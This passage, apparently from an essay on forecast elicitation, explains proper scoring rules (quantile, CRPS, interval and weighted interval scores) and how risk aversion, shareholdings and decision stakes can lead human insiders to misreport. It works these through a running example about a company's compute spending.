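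Quantiles also convert directly from dollars to logarithms, which is useful for a quantity that can double in a year. If the insider gives a 90% chance that spending will be at most $76bn, they also give a 90% chance that its logarithm will be at most the logarithm of $76bn. This works because taking logarithms keeps outcomes in the same order, and quantiles depend only on the order.

Means also depend on the distances between outcomes, so they can change with the scale. The colleague's mean is $72.5bn, but averaging the logarithm of spending and converting the result back to dollars gives $69.6bn. Their median is $60bn on both scales. Someone who asked for expected spending and later for expected growth in doublings could easily think the colleague had changed their mind.

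The elicitor can also change the scale of the score. Gneiting gives a general form for scores that elicit the quantile at level τ:

loss = (1{y ≤ q} − τ)(g(q) − g(y)),

where g is any increasing function. Under mild conditions, no other kind of score does the job. Setting g(x) = x gives the ordinary quantile score, and setting g to the base-2 logarithm measures the loss in doublings, as with the CRPS.

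If a forecaster's 90% quantile for a benchmark score is 98%, the report is the same whether the elicitor works in percentage points or log odds. If the question is about the failure rate instead, the order of the quantiles reverses, and the same belief gives a 10% quantile of 2%.

### From quantiles back to the whole curve

An elicitor who asked for every quantile would end up with the CRPS. Write q(τ) for the quantile of the report G at level τ, and QS(τ) for its quantile score. Then

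CRPS(G, y) = 2∫QS(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

The CRPS integrates G(x)² over the values x below the outcome y. G(x)² equals the integral of 2τ from 0 to G(x), and the levels τ in this range are those whose quantiles q(τ) lie below x. Reversing the order of integration gives the contribution of each level. A level whose quantile lies below y contributes 2τ at every x from q(τ) to y, for a total of 2τ(y − q(τ)), which is twice its quantile score. Above y, the CRPS integrates (1 − G(x))², and the same steps give 2(1 − τ)(q(τ) − y) for each level whose quantile lies above y.

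For the honest report and spending of $70bn, the quantile scores integrate to 2.92. Doubling this gives 5.83, the CRPS found earlier. (Authors put the factor of two in different places. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, include it in the quantile score itself, so anyone comparing published losses should check which version they have.)

### Intervals

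People often find it easier to give a range than separate quantiles. A central 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, so the insider's is $44bn to $76bn. The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the loss is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval).

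Here α is 0.2, so each $1bn outside the interval adds 10 to the loss. If the company spends $70bn, the loss is just the interval's width, 32. If it spends $80bn, the loss is 32 + 10 × 4 = 72.

The interval score is the sum of the quantile scores for the two ends, multiplied by 2/α, so the insider does best by giving both quantiles honestly. If the outcome is $80bn, each end has a quantile score of 3.6, and the interval score is 10 × 7.2 = 72. Because the multiplication makes losses larger, an honest insider expects to lose 36, and the elicitor would have to cut k to about $185 per unit to keep the average deduction at $6,670, as under the CRPS.

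Gneiting and Raftery trace the score back to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. Other proper scores for central intervals exist, but Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, found that this one is essentially the only one that treats misses above and below alike and doesn't change when the forecast and outcome shift by the same amount.

Epidemiologists combine the scores for several intervals into one number. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalizations in the United States, asked each team for a median and 11 central intervals, from 10% to 98%. Earlier flu-forecasting contests used bins, but Bracher and colleagues explain that COVID numbers varied too much between places and weeks to set sensible bins under time pressure. An elicitor who doesn't know whether spending will grow by 10% or triple has a similar problem.

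The weighted interval score for K intervals and a median m is

(½|y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × interval score over the K intervals) / (K + ½).

With these weights, the weighted interval score equals twice the average quantile score of the reported quantiles, so it approximates the CRPS. If the insider gives only a median and an 80% interval and the company spends $70bn, the weighted interval score is 5.5, compared with a CRPS of 5.8. With the Hub's 23 quantiles it is 5.2. The longer list gives a worse approximation here because its levels are more closely spaced in the tails, where this insider's losses are small. When Bracher and colleagues compared 26 models from the 2016/17 flu season, average weighted interval scores and average CRPS agreed almost perfectly. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasts based on wastewater, calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard in its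 field.

An elicitor can also split the score into parts to understand a bad result. When spending is $80bn, the loss of 72 consists of 32 for the interval's width and 40 for guessing too low. Over many questions, an insider whose losses come mostly from width is cautious or poorly informed. One whose losses come mostly from outcomes above their intervals is forecasting too low, for whatever reason.

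### Gaming coverage

Checking how often the intervals contain the outcome may seem simpler. If an insider gives 80% intervals for 50 quantities, about 40 should contain the true value, so the elicitor could pay a bonus to every insider whose coverage is close to 80%.

An insider can earn that bonus without knowing anything. Four times in five, they report an interval from $0 to $200bn, which always contains the outcome. The fifth time, they report a single point, which almost never does. Their coverage is 80%, but the elicitor learns nothing about spending. Under the interval score, the wide interval loses 200 every time, and even a well-chosen point of $60bn loses 100 on average, because each $1bn of error adds 10 to the loss. The strategy loses 180 on average, five times the 36 for honest reporting.

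Rewarding narrow intervals as well as coverage doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the insider in the running example reports $40bn to $80bn four times in five and exactly $60bn the fifth time. The coverage is 80% and the average width is $32bn, the same as for honest reports of $44bn to $76bn. The interval score still distinguishes the two strategies, and the dishonest one has an average loss of 52.

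Sometimes the trick even reduces the average width. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, imagine two doctors whose patients recover within four years in 60% of cases and within five years in 80%. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob tells three quarters of his patients "zero to five years" and the rest, picked at random, that they will recover immediately. Both doctors are right 60% of the time, but Bob's intervals average 3.75 years and Alice's average four. Bob's average is shorter because the fifth year adds enough coverage for him to give a quarter of his patients zero-length intervals, which reduce the average by more than the longer intervals increase it.

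Gneiting and Raftery found the same pattern in a simulation of 100,000 forecasts, where no one was trying to cheat. They used a formula that produced the narrowest 95% intervals on average. These intervals had almost exactly the right coverage and were 5% narrower than the standard ones. But the formula saved width by shrinking the interval to a single point when uncertainty was greatest, and its interval score was worse than that of the standard intervals.

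A fixed bonus for each hit, minus a charge for width, fails in a different way. Suppose the elicitor charges $1,000 for each $1bn of width and pays $30,000 if the interval contains the outcome. Each extra $1bn of width raises the insider's chance of a hit by 2.5 percentage points. That is worth $750, less than the charge, so the insider does best by shrinking the interval to a point. With a $50,000 bonus, the same width is worth $1,250, so the insider does best by reporting the whole range from $40bn to $80bn. No bonus makes $44bn to $76bn the single best answer. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, warn that such linear trade-offs between width and coverage typically favour ever shorter intervals, a problem known as the Casella paradox.

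*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) describes checking coverage separately for wide and narrow intervals, which elicitors can do with intervals they have already collected. An insider who mixed very wide and very narrow intervals to reach the target coverage would have 100% coverage on the wide ones and close to none on the narrow ones. For new questions, it's better to use the interval score from the start.

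An elicitor should ask for the 10% and 90% quantiles by name rather than for "an interval with 80% probability", because more than one interval can fit that description. For the insider in the running example, $40bn to $72bn, $44bn to $76bn and $48bn to $80bn all have an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Someone hoping for a larger budget could give the highest of these without saying anything false. Brehmer and Gneiting explain that no score can elicit an interval with 80% probability in general, and they prove that none can elicit the shortest such interval for many realistic kinds of belief.

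Coverage can mislead even when everyone is honest if the quantity takes only a few values. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example that fits a very small benchmark. Suppose a researcher gives a model a 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% chance of solving zero, one, two and three problems. "One to two" and "zero to three" are then both correct central 80% intervals with the same expected interval score, but the first has 80% coverage and the second has 100%. If a researcher's intervals contain the outcome more often than they should, the reason may only be that the test has few problems.

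### Beyond the outermost quantile

Suppose the insider reports 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of $44bn, $60bn and $76bn. These could come from the even spread up to $80bn, or from someone who holds the same belief up to $76bn but spreads the last 10% of probability evenly from $76bn to $200bn. This second person sees an 8% chance of spending above $100bn, and their mean is $66bn instead of $60bn. A quantile specifies how much probability lies above it but not how far up that probability extends, so both people report the same three quantiles and receive the same payment whatever happens.

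The gap is larger when the outermost quantiles are less extreme. On many questions, Murphy and colleagues asked for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, which don't show how probability is distributed within the lowest and highest quarters. The elicitor can estimate the chance of a boom by fitting a smooth curve through the answers, but the estimate depends mostly on the choice of curve.

Asking for a 99% quantile would separate the two people above, since the first would say $79.6bn and the second $187.6bn. But forecasts that agree at the 99% quantile can still differ beyond it, and Bracher and colleagues note that forecasters may not be comfortable giving very extreme quantiles. They also note that outcomes often fall beyond the last quantile when there are many questions. With 50 states and a 98% interval for each, even a perfect forecaster should expect about one miss a week. They therefore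 advise against estimating a logarithmic score from quantiles, because the result would depend on assumptions about the unreported tails.

An elicitor might instead want average spending in the highest 10% of cases. This is a popular measure of risk in finance, but Gneiting proved that no score can elicit it on its own, because each insider's own belief determines which cases count as the highest 10%. The elicitor can avoid this problem by using a fixed threshold, asking for the probability that spending will exceed $100bn and, separately, for mean spending if it does. The second answer is scored with squared error, and the question is cancelled if spending stays below $100bn. The second person's honest answers would be 8% and $150bn.

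## How much a score pays for honesty

A strictly proper score gives the honest report the lowest expected loss, but other reports can come very close. Suppose the insider in the running example moves their distribution up by $4bn, so it runs from $44bn to $84bn. Under the CRPS, this adds ∫(G(x) − F(x))² dx = 0.387 to their expected loss. At $1,000 per unit, the misreport costs them $387 on average. If the elicitor asks only for the median and uses the quantile score, saying $64bn instead of $60bn costs them $200 on average.

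| Amount added to the forecast | Whole distribution, CRPS | Median only, quantile score |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $25 | $12.50 |
| $2bn | $98 | $50 |
| $4bn | $387 | $200 |
| $8bn | $1,493 | $800 |
| $16bn | $5,547 | $3,200 |

Doubling a small misreport roughly quadruples its expected cost, because the expected loss is lowest at the truthful report and therefore flat there. An insider whose median is $60bn loses almost nothing by reporting slightly more, since the outcome is as likely to be above the report as below it. At $64bn, the insider believes there is a 60% chance that the outcome will be lower than the report, and each further $1bn costs about $100. An insider who gains $100 from every $1bn they add would therefore report $64bn.

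Misreporting is also cheaper for insiders who know less. An insider who has narrowed the range to $50bn–$70bn would pay $747 for the $4bn shift under the CRPS and $400 under the quantile score, about twice what the insider who is still unsure would pay.

The shifted report scores better than the honest one whenever spending exceeds $62bn, which the insider thinks has a 45% chance of happening. They would have to answer about 140 similar questions before the average advantage of honesty was twice its standard error, so few people could learn from experience that honest reports score better on average.

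For an insider who earns $300,000 a year and holds company shares worth $1m, $387 is about a third of a day's pay, or the effect of a 0.04% change in the share price. A high forecast could plausibly bring a larger reward, such as a bigger budget for the insider's team. To make the $4bn shift cost the insider a month's salary, the elicitor would have to raise k to about $65,000. An honest insider would then expect to lose about $430,000 on this one question, and the fee would have to cover that loss.

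### What caution does to a report

Larger payments also make risk aversion distort reports more. With $100,000 of other wealth, the cautious insider who sees a 25% chance that spending will exceed $70bn did best by reporting 25.1% when k was $1,000. If the elicitor raises both k and the fee to $65,000, the insider's best report is about 28.7%.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, give a general formula for such distortions. Write p for the insider's probability of each outcome and m for the marginal value of money there, meaning how much they would value one more dollar if that outcome happened. The probability they report for outcome i is

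pᵢmᵢ / (the sum of pⱼmⱼ over all outcomes j).

When the insider considers a small change to their report, they weight the resulting change in payment in each outcome by p times m. A risk-neutral person whose probabilities were proportional to those products would use the same relative weights, and a proper score leads that person to report those probabilities.

With more than two outcomes, a cautious forecaster reports probabilities that are closer together than the ones they believe, though an individual probability can move away from an even split. In an example from Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller that uses the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes the chances are 30%, 5% and 65% reports about 35%, 14% and 51%.

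This can make the elicitor choose the worse of two options. Suppose the same forecaster assesses two data-centre projects that could finish early, on time or late. They think the first has a 68% chance of finishing early and a 32% chance of finishing late, while the second has a one-third chance of each outcome. They report the second project's probabilities honestly because those are already equal. But they report a 41% chance that the first will be late, so a company that only wants to avoid lateness picks the second, even though it is more likely to be late.

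Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller assume a score that ignores the order of outcomes, but the same reasoning applies to the CRPS. Its payments are lowest when spending lands at either end of the insider's range, so a cautious insider gives both ends a little extra probability. The effect is small. With logarithmic satisfaction and $100,000 of wealth, the insider's 10% quantile moves from $44bn to about $43.8bn, and the median stays at $60bn. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2012), in *Scoring rules for subjective probability distributions*, similarly found that under a popular score for whole distributions, realistic levels of risk aversion leave most important features of a reported distribution nearly intact, provided people maximize expected utility.

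An elicitor who is still worried could instead try the rule that Chambers, Healy and Lambert construct in *Dual Scoring*. It limits how far anyone will misreport, as long as their risk aversion is bounded.

### Shares as a reason to forecast low

Shares can distort the forecast much more. Suppose the insider's total wealth, mostly company shares, will be $1m if the company spends $40bn on compute and $2m if it spends $80bn, rising steadily in between. If their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to them when spending is $40bn as when it is $80bn. A low forecast therefore acts as insurance, because it pays more when spending is low and their shares are worth less.

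The score payment is tiny beside the shares, so we can ignore it and treat the marginal value of money as proportional to 1/y, where y is spending. The formula then gives the insider's best report a median of $56.6bn instead of $60bn. A risk-neutral insider gives the same answer when the elicitor scores errors as a percentage of actual spending, because that also weights each outcome by 1/y. If investors disliked heavy spending and the shares fell as it rose, the insider would forecast too high instead.

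The insider gains only about $158 net from this insurance. Distorting the whole distribution lowers their expected payment by $158, and they value the protection at about twice that. Many people wouldn't bother, and a slight dislike of misleading colleagues would stop most of the rest. But the elicitor can't remove the distortion by cutting k, because the weights come from the shares. A smaller k only makes both honesty and insurance less worthwhile.

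De Finetti hoped that small payments would solve the problem, since people value small sums roughly in proportion to their size. Kadane and Winkler showed in 1988 that small payments aren't enough. The insider's wealth, apart from the payments for forecasting, must also be independent of the outcome (the no-stakes condition). Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld explain that outside stakes can distort answers whether the elicitor uses scoring rules, lotteries or promissory notes (which pay a fixed sum if an event happens).

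A market in equilibrium is an especially extreme case. Someone who can trade freely on an outcome keeps buying or selling until their belief, reweighted by the marginal value of money to them in each outcome, matches the market's odds. A small side payment for a forecast then elicits the market price, which the elicitor could have looked up.

An employee with shares in the company fails the no-stakes condition on almost any question about the company's future. Karni and Safra concluded in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996) that beliefs can't be elicited from choices in such cases, because different combinations of belief and stake can lead to the same choices. A colleague with no shares who honestly thinks low spending is more likely, with a median of $56.6bn, could give exactly the same report as the insider. An elicitor who doesn't know who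 owns what can't tell from the report which of them gave it.

Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, offer two solutions. The first assumes a limit to how much satisfaction money can bring. If the prizes are close enough to that limit, the insider's other wealth hardly matters, but for someone with $2m of shares the prizes would have to be enormous. The second is to infer the person's stakes from their earlier choices before asking for probabilities.

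An employer may already know how many shares each member of staff holds, and could try to reverse the reweighting. To do so, it would have to guess how cautious the insider is, and a wrong guess can distort an honest report. If a risk-neutral insider honestly reported a median of $60bn, correcting for logarithmic satisfaction would change it to $63.2bn. It is probably better to ask people without large holdings as well and see whether their answers differ.

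### Paying in lottery tickets

*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) proposes a simple way to pay in lottery tickets, so that risk aversion no longer matters. The elicitor calculates the insider's loss, draws a random number, and pays a fixed prize if the loss is smaller than the number. In the running example, the largest possible loss is 200, so the number is drawn uniformly from 0 to 200. An honest insider then has a 96.7% chance of winning, and any other report lowers that chance.

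The incentive to report honestly is still weak. Moving the distribution up by $4bn lowers the chance of winning by only 0.19 percentage points. With a $10,000 prize, that is an expected loss of $19. The prize would have to be $200,000 to match the earlier $387.

Paying in lottery tickets doesn't remove the effect of outside stakes either. The insider with shares still values the prize more when spending is low, so they want a better chance of winning it then. Even with a $200,000 prize, the best median for them to report is $56.8bn, close to the $56.6bn they would report if paid in money.

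The rule can also fail to get honest reports from people who have no stake in the outcome. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) found that people reported less honestly when they knew more about the rule's incentives. Hossain and Okui's own experiments, however, favoured the rule over the quadratic score paid in money.

The participants were students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a random draw selected a red or a blue urn, and the students reported the probability that it was red. The experimenters told them this probability, so they didn't have to estimate it. When the chance of red was 80%, reporting 80% gave a student an 84% overall chance of winning $8. Reporting 70% lowered that chance to 83%, and reporting 60% lowered it to 80%, which reduced the student's expected winnings by 8 and 32 cents, respectively.

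Danz and colleagues told all the students that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of winning, then varied what else each group of about 60 learned.

| What else students learned about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A description of the rule in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The chance of winning with each urn, for any report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
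| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

The false reports in the 41.5% group missed by 17 percentage points on average, too far to be slips of the mouse, and they leaned towards 50%. Another group started without the numbers but saw their chances of winning after each round, and its share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

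Hedging looks attractive because someone who reports 70% instead of 80% loses five percentage points of winning chance if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. It is easy to overlook that the gain is only a quarter as likely as the loss. A report of 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whether the urn is red or blue, and some students wrote that they stayed at 50% for safety. Yet students who were more risk-averse in a separate test were no more likely to misreport. When Danz and colleagues offered 162 other people the same pairs of winning chances without mentioning beliefs, most failed to choose the best pair.

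This bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on competition and asked participants how likely they were to have come first in their group. When participants weren't given numbers about the payment, men put their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When they were given the numbers, the gap shrank to four points and was no longer statistically significant. An elicitor comparing the confidence of two research teams could miss a real difference in the same way.

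Insiders at AI companies may be better with probabilities than the average student, but it isn't obvious that this would keep them from making false reports. Higher scores on a short reasoning test predicted fewer false reports only in the group with the calculator. The practical advice is to tell staff that honesty gives them the best chance, describe the rule in words and leave out the table of payments. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this, because incentives are supposed to work when people understand them. Leaving out the table also won't stop staff who like puzzles from working it out.

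They suggest simpler questions instead, such as offering a prize for a guess that lands close enough to the outcome. That would fail badly in the running example, because every guess from $45bn to $75bn has the same 25% chance of landing within $5bn of the outcome, so the insider can pick whichever suits them. They also suggest asking only which of a few ranges a belief falls in, which is safer.

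### Experiments with whole distributions

Most of this evidence concerns a single probability. *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues, 2014) elicited whole distributions from 126 students at Georgia State University. The students watched a cage of 100 red and white balls spin for ten turns, then guessed the percentage that were red by spreading 100 tokens over ten ranges. The quadratic score determined each student's reward, which was money for 65 of them and a chance to win a prize for the other 61.

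In the money group, a student who put every token in the right range earned $50, and one who put them all in a wrong range earned nothing. Spreading the tokens evenly guaranteed $27.50. In theory, caution hardly affects such reports, so the two groups should have given similar answers, and they did. The lottery group's averages were 2.07 percentage points higher, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Across both groups, the average report was 96% of the true percentage.

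These results are encouraging, but the test was easy to pass. A null result from 126 people can't rule out a difference of a few points. Caution should mainly make a report wider, but the test compared averages, which would stay the same if beliefs were symmetric. A few people also had a large effect on the results. In one session, 11% of the balls were red but the money group's average was 25%, which fell to 16% without three students who seemed to have misunderstood the task. Nobody had a stake in the colour of the balls, an assumption that Harrison and colleagues say may be less natural outside the laboratory.

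Payment may not always be worth the trouble. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon's experiment in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* compared several incentive schemes with simply asking people what they thought. The schemes with better theoretical properties didn't always produce better data. But Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paid answers were better than unpaid ones.

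### Paying for the work of finding out

A score does more to reward research than to discourage small lies. Suppose the insider could learn whether spending will be above or below $60bn by reading contracts for a day. This would halve the width of their range and therefore their expected loss, so they would earn another $3,333 on average. If they value a day of their time at $2,000, they will do the research. Under the same score, a $4bn misreport would lose them only $387 on average.

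An insider earns much less from weak evidence. A rumour with a 55% chance of being right about whether spending will be above or below $60bn is worth $33 to the insider. The value of evidence grows with the square of how far it moves the insider's belief, so an insider has good reason to look for one decisive document and little reason to collect small clues.

The fee must cover both the work and the expected loss, so for the day of reading it must be at least $2,000 + $3,333 = $5,333. Anyone who takes that fee and skips the work has an expected net loss of $1,333.

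Contract theory, which studies how to pay people whose knowledge or effort the payer can't observe, treats a scoring rule as a menu of contracts. Each possible report corresponds to a list of payments, one for each outcome, and the insider chooses the list that looks best given their belief. A bonus that depends on an employee's forecast and the result is also such a menu, so it must be a proper scoring rule to reward honesty.

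A further problem is that employees rarely agree to owe their employer money. Suppose the elicitor therefore never lets the payment fall below zero, and sets the fee at $6,667, just enough to cover the worst loss of an honest insider who has done the reading. The insider then has the following options.

| What the insider does | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Reads the contracts and reports honestly | $3,333 |
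| Skips the reading and reports honestly | $1,283 |
| Skips the reading and pretends to know which half is right | $1,667 |

Bluffing now pays better than admitting ignorance, because the insider no longer bears the full penalty for being wrong. The reading adds only $1,667 to what a bluffer earns, so it isn't worth $2,000 of effort. The elicitor could restore the original incentives by setting a fee high enough that the payment never reaches zero. Even if the elicitor accepted only reports between $40bn and $80bn, that fee would be $40,000, and the insider would keep nearly $37,000 on average for a day's work, an excess payment that economists call a rent.

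A narrower question would cost less. The elicitor could ask only whether spending will exceed $60bn and pay a little over $4,000 for the right answer. An insider who guessed would earn about $2,000 on average, and one who did the reading would earn the whole prize, so the reading would be barely worth doing. But the elicitor would learn much less about the insider's belief.

Stronger incentives also expose insiders to more risk, for which they will want compensation. In the running example, the payment for an honest forecast has a standard deviation of about $3,000 when k is $1,000. An insider with $1m of wealth and logarithmic utility would want about $4 extra for this risk. If k were $65,000, they would want about $19,000.

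Unlike with outside consultants, an employer can see some of what in-house experts do. A manager can give someone a day to read the contracts and ask for notes at the end, which costs far less than score-based payments large enough to make them do the reading unprompted. Large payments for forecasts can also draw staff away from unscored work. If one day of research on a spending question earns $3,333, a researcher on $300,000 a year makes nearly three times their usual daily pay by putting their own project aside.

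## When the report moves a decision the insider cares about

If a finance committee reads the insider's forecast before setting the compute budget, the insider can gain from a higher number. Suppose the insider gains b = $100 for each $1bn increase in the number the committee acts on. That is a ten-millionth of the increase, and a 0.1 percentage point better chance of a $100,000 bonus would be worth that much. The rest of the running example stays the same, including k = $1,000.

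This small stake can move the committee's number by $4bn or by nearly $13bn, depending on the score the elicitor uses and the feature of the report the committee acts on.

### A steady gain from higher numbers

Under the quantile score, raising a report q by $1bn costs the insider about k(F(q) − τ). With this stake, it also earns them b. The two are equal when

F(q) = τ + b/k.

When b/k is 0.1, the insider reports a quantile ten percentage points too high. If the elicitor asks for the median, the insider gives their 60% quantile, which is the $64bn found earlier.

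When the elicitor asks for the 90% quantile, the insider reports at least $80bn, the top of their range. Above $80bn, they are certain that spending will fall short of the report, so each further $1bn costs them 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and earns them $100. They are therefore indifferent between all reports from $80bn to $200bn. If each further $1bn earned them $101, they would report the $200bn limit. For any quantile τ, the insider reports the limit once b exceeds k(1 − τ). A company would use high quantiles to reserve capacity, but even a small stake in higher numbers makes those quantiles useless.

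Now let the elicitor collect a whole distribution, pay by the CRPS and pass the mean to the committee. Lowering the reported curve G by one percentage point across a $1bn stretch raises the mean by $10m. At each value x, the insider therefore chooses G(x) to minimize

k(G(x) − F(x))² + bG(x),

which gives G(x) = F(x) − b/(2k), or zero where that would be negative.

Here b/(2k) is 5%. The reported curve stays at zero up to $42bn, runs five percentage points below the honest curve up to $80bn, and stays at 95% until $200bn, where it must jump to 100%. In effect, the insider moves the lowest 5% of their probability from between $40bn and $42bn to exactly $200bn. The median rises by only $2bn, but the mean rises from $60bn to about $68bn. The misreport costs the insider $397 and earns them $795.

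Most of that rise depends on the ceiling. If the elicitor accepted nothing above $100bn, the mean would rise only to about $63bn. But a low ceiling would also prevent an insider who honestly saw a chance of a boom from reporting it.

Using the median instead would seem to solve the problem, since a few percent of probability at $200bn barely affects it. In fact the distortion gets worse. To move the median up to some value m, the insider only has to hold the reported curve just under 50% from $60bn to m, and can report honestly everywhere else. Extending this flat stretch by $1bn costs about k(F(m) − ½)², so the insider stops when

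F(m) = ½ + √(b/k).

The square root of 0.1 is 0.316, so the reported median is the insider's 81.6% quantile, about $72.6bn. The misreport costs $422 and earns $1,265.

The quantile score penalizes only errors in the number the committee uses, while the CRPS penalizes errors across the whole curve. Just above $60bn, the honest curve is already close to 50%, so flattening it there adds almost no CRPS penalty. The two scores differ most when the insider's stake is small.

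| Insider's gain per $1bn | Median, quantile score | Mean, CRPS | Median, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60.0bn | $60.0bn | $60.0bn |
| $1 | $60.04bn | $60.1bn | $61.3bn |
| $10 | $60.4bn | $60.8bn | $64.0bn |
| $100 | $64.0bn | $68.0bn | $72.6bn |

To keep the reported median within $1bn of the truth when b is $100, the elicitor would need a k of $4,000 under the quantile score and $160,000 under the CRPS. An honest insider would then expect to lose $20,000 under the quantile score and more than $1m under the CRPS. An elicitor who knows that somebody will act on the median should therefore score the median directly, even if they also want the rest of the curve.

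These optimal misreports look strange. The last one assigns no probability to anything between $60bn and $72.6bn and a 32% chance to almost exactly $72.6bn. An insider who wanted to seem sincere would smooth it out and accept a smaller gain. But if the elicitor asks for only three quantiles, the report won't show the strange shape.

### A trigger at 20%

Some decisions depend on whether a reported probability crosses a threshold. Company safety policies often work this way, and the question Anthropic asked its staff about Claude Opus 4.6 concerned one such threshold. In the spending example, suppose the committee will review all hardware contracts if the reported chance of spending above $70bn reaches 20%. The insider believes the chance is 25%, but the review would delay their own project for months.

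Under the CRPS, getting just below 20% costs the insider about $1.67. They raise the reported curve at $70bn from 75% to just over 80%, keep it flat until the honest curve reaches the same height at about $72bn, and report honestly everywhere else. The mean falls by only $50m and the median stays the same, so the change would look unimportant to anyone comparing this report with an honest one, even though only one of the two leads to a review.

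The cost of misreporting grows with the cube of the distance between the report and the belief. A ten-point misreport costs about $13 and a twenty-point one $107. If avoiding the review is worth $500 to the insider, they would report just under 20% even if they believed the probability was as high as 53%, assuming their range was still $40bn wide. An insider who wanted a review could just as cheaply report 20% when they believed 15%.

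Scoring the probability of exceeding $70bn separately makes misreporting more expensive. With a Brier score at $1,000 per unit, reporting 20% instead of 25% would cost the insider only $2.50 more. At $200,000 per unit it would cost $500 more, enough to stop this insider. But an honest insider would then expect to lose $37,500 on the question, and the fee would have to cover that.

The elicitor can get the same protection for much less with a bet. Anyone who reports 20% or more receives $8,000 if spending exceeds $70bn and pays $2,000 if it doesn't. Anyone who reports less gets no bet. At exactly 20% the bet is worth nothing on average, and at 25% it is worth $500, which the insider gives up by reporting 19%. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, since reports of 21% and 90% earn the same bet, so the elicitor would still need the CRPS for the rest of the distribution. (An insider who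 signs purchase orders could also win the bet by pushing spending over $70bn.)

Neither version deters misreporting by an insider whose belief is just above the 20% line. An insider who believes 21% gives up only $100 by avoiding the bet and loses only $20 under the heavy Brier score, so with $500 at stake, they would still misreport in either case. The extra score shrinks the range of beliefs from which misreporting pays from 20–53% to 20–25%.

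### Taking the stake back out

If the elicitor knows the insider's stake, they can subtract it from the payment. In the budget example, the insider would receive the fee, minus k times the loss, minus $100 for each $1bn in the number the committee acts on. The last deduction cancels the insider's gain from a bigger budget, so the score alone determines their best report.

With the quantile score, the elicitor can do this just by changing the question. To learn the median, they ask for the 40% quantile and score the answer at that level. The insider again reports a quantile ten points too high, which is the median, $60bn. Compared with scoring the median, this charges the insider $100 for each $1bn reported and returns $100 for each $1bn of actual spending, which the report can't change. But a colleague with no stake in the budget would answer $56bn, so the elicitor has to know who has a stake.

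In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Craig Boutilier calls such payments compensation rules. When the elicitor will choose one of several decisions after reading the forecast, he proves that a payment makes honesty optimal if and only if it equals a proper score minus the value to the insider of the decision the report led to.

In the trigger example, where avoiding the review is worth $500 to the insider, the elicitor could either deduct $500 when the report leads to no review or add $500 when it leads to one. Both remove the reason to misreport, but the deduction may persuade the insider to say nothing. If they expect the committee to skip the review unless somebody raises the alarm, they can stay silent and avoid both the review and the deduction. Boutilier therefore defines a "strong participation" condition, under which an honest insider never expects to do worse than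 by staying silent, whatever the committee would decide without their report. Adding the $500 satisfies this condition as long as the insider doesn't expect to lose money on the rest of the payment.

The compensation needed can be as large as the biggest difference that the decision makes to the insider. The cheapest people to ask are therefore those who want the same decision as the elicitor, or who don't care much either way. Boutilier also notes that managers can require employees to forecast, even if the employees expect to lose by it. That stops employees from staying silent, but they would probably still resent having their pay docked because their team got a budget.

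An elicitor who doesn't want to pay compensation might keep the trigger secret instead. Boutilier points out that this reduces the incentive to misreport without removing it. Secrecy helps little unless the score also imposes a large penalty for misreporting. If the insider knows only that the trigger is somewhere between 10% and 30%, with every value equally likely, each percentage point they take off their report lowers the chance of a review by five points, which is worth $25. Under the CRPS alone, they would lower their report from 25% to 10%, gaining $375 at a cost of $45. With the Brier score added at $200,000 per unit, they would lower it by only about 0.6 points.

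### When the elicitor doesn't know the stake

Few elicitors could say how much a bigger budget is worth to a particular member of staff. Boutilier considers elicitors who know only that the value of each decision to the insider lies in a range of width δ, and who choose a figure from each range. The insider can then gain at most 2δ by misreporting. Choosing the same point in every range, such as the midpoint, lowers this limit to δ, because errors in the same direction cancel out when the insider compares two decisions.

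A limit on the gain also limits the size of the misreport, as long as the score penalizes large ones heavily. If δ is $200 and the elicitor uses midpoints and the $200,000 Brier score, no insider will move their reported probability by more than 3.2 percentage points. A misreport matters only if it changes the decision, so the penalties need to be steep only near the trigger. Boutilier adds that misreports there cost the elicitor little if the elicitor chose the trigger to maximize their own expected benefit, because they are then almost indifferent between the two decisions at that point. A committee that picked 20% because it was a round number can't rely on this argument.

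For the budget forecast, the distortion that remains after compensation depends on the score. Suppose the insider's true gain is between $80 and $120 per $1bn and the elicitor deducts $100, leaving a stake of at most $20 in either direction. Under the quantile score, the reported median will be between $59.2bn and $60.8bn. Under the CRPS, it could be from $54.3bn to $65.7bn, so even fairly accurate compensation leaves a serious distortion if the committee reads the median off a curve.

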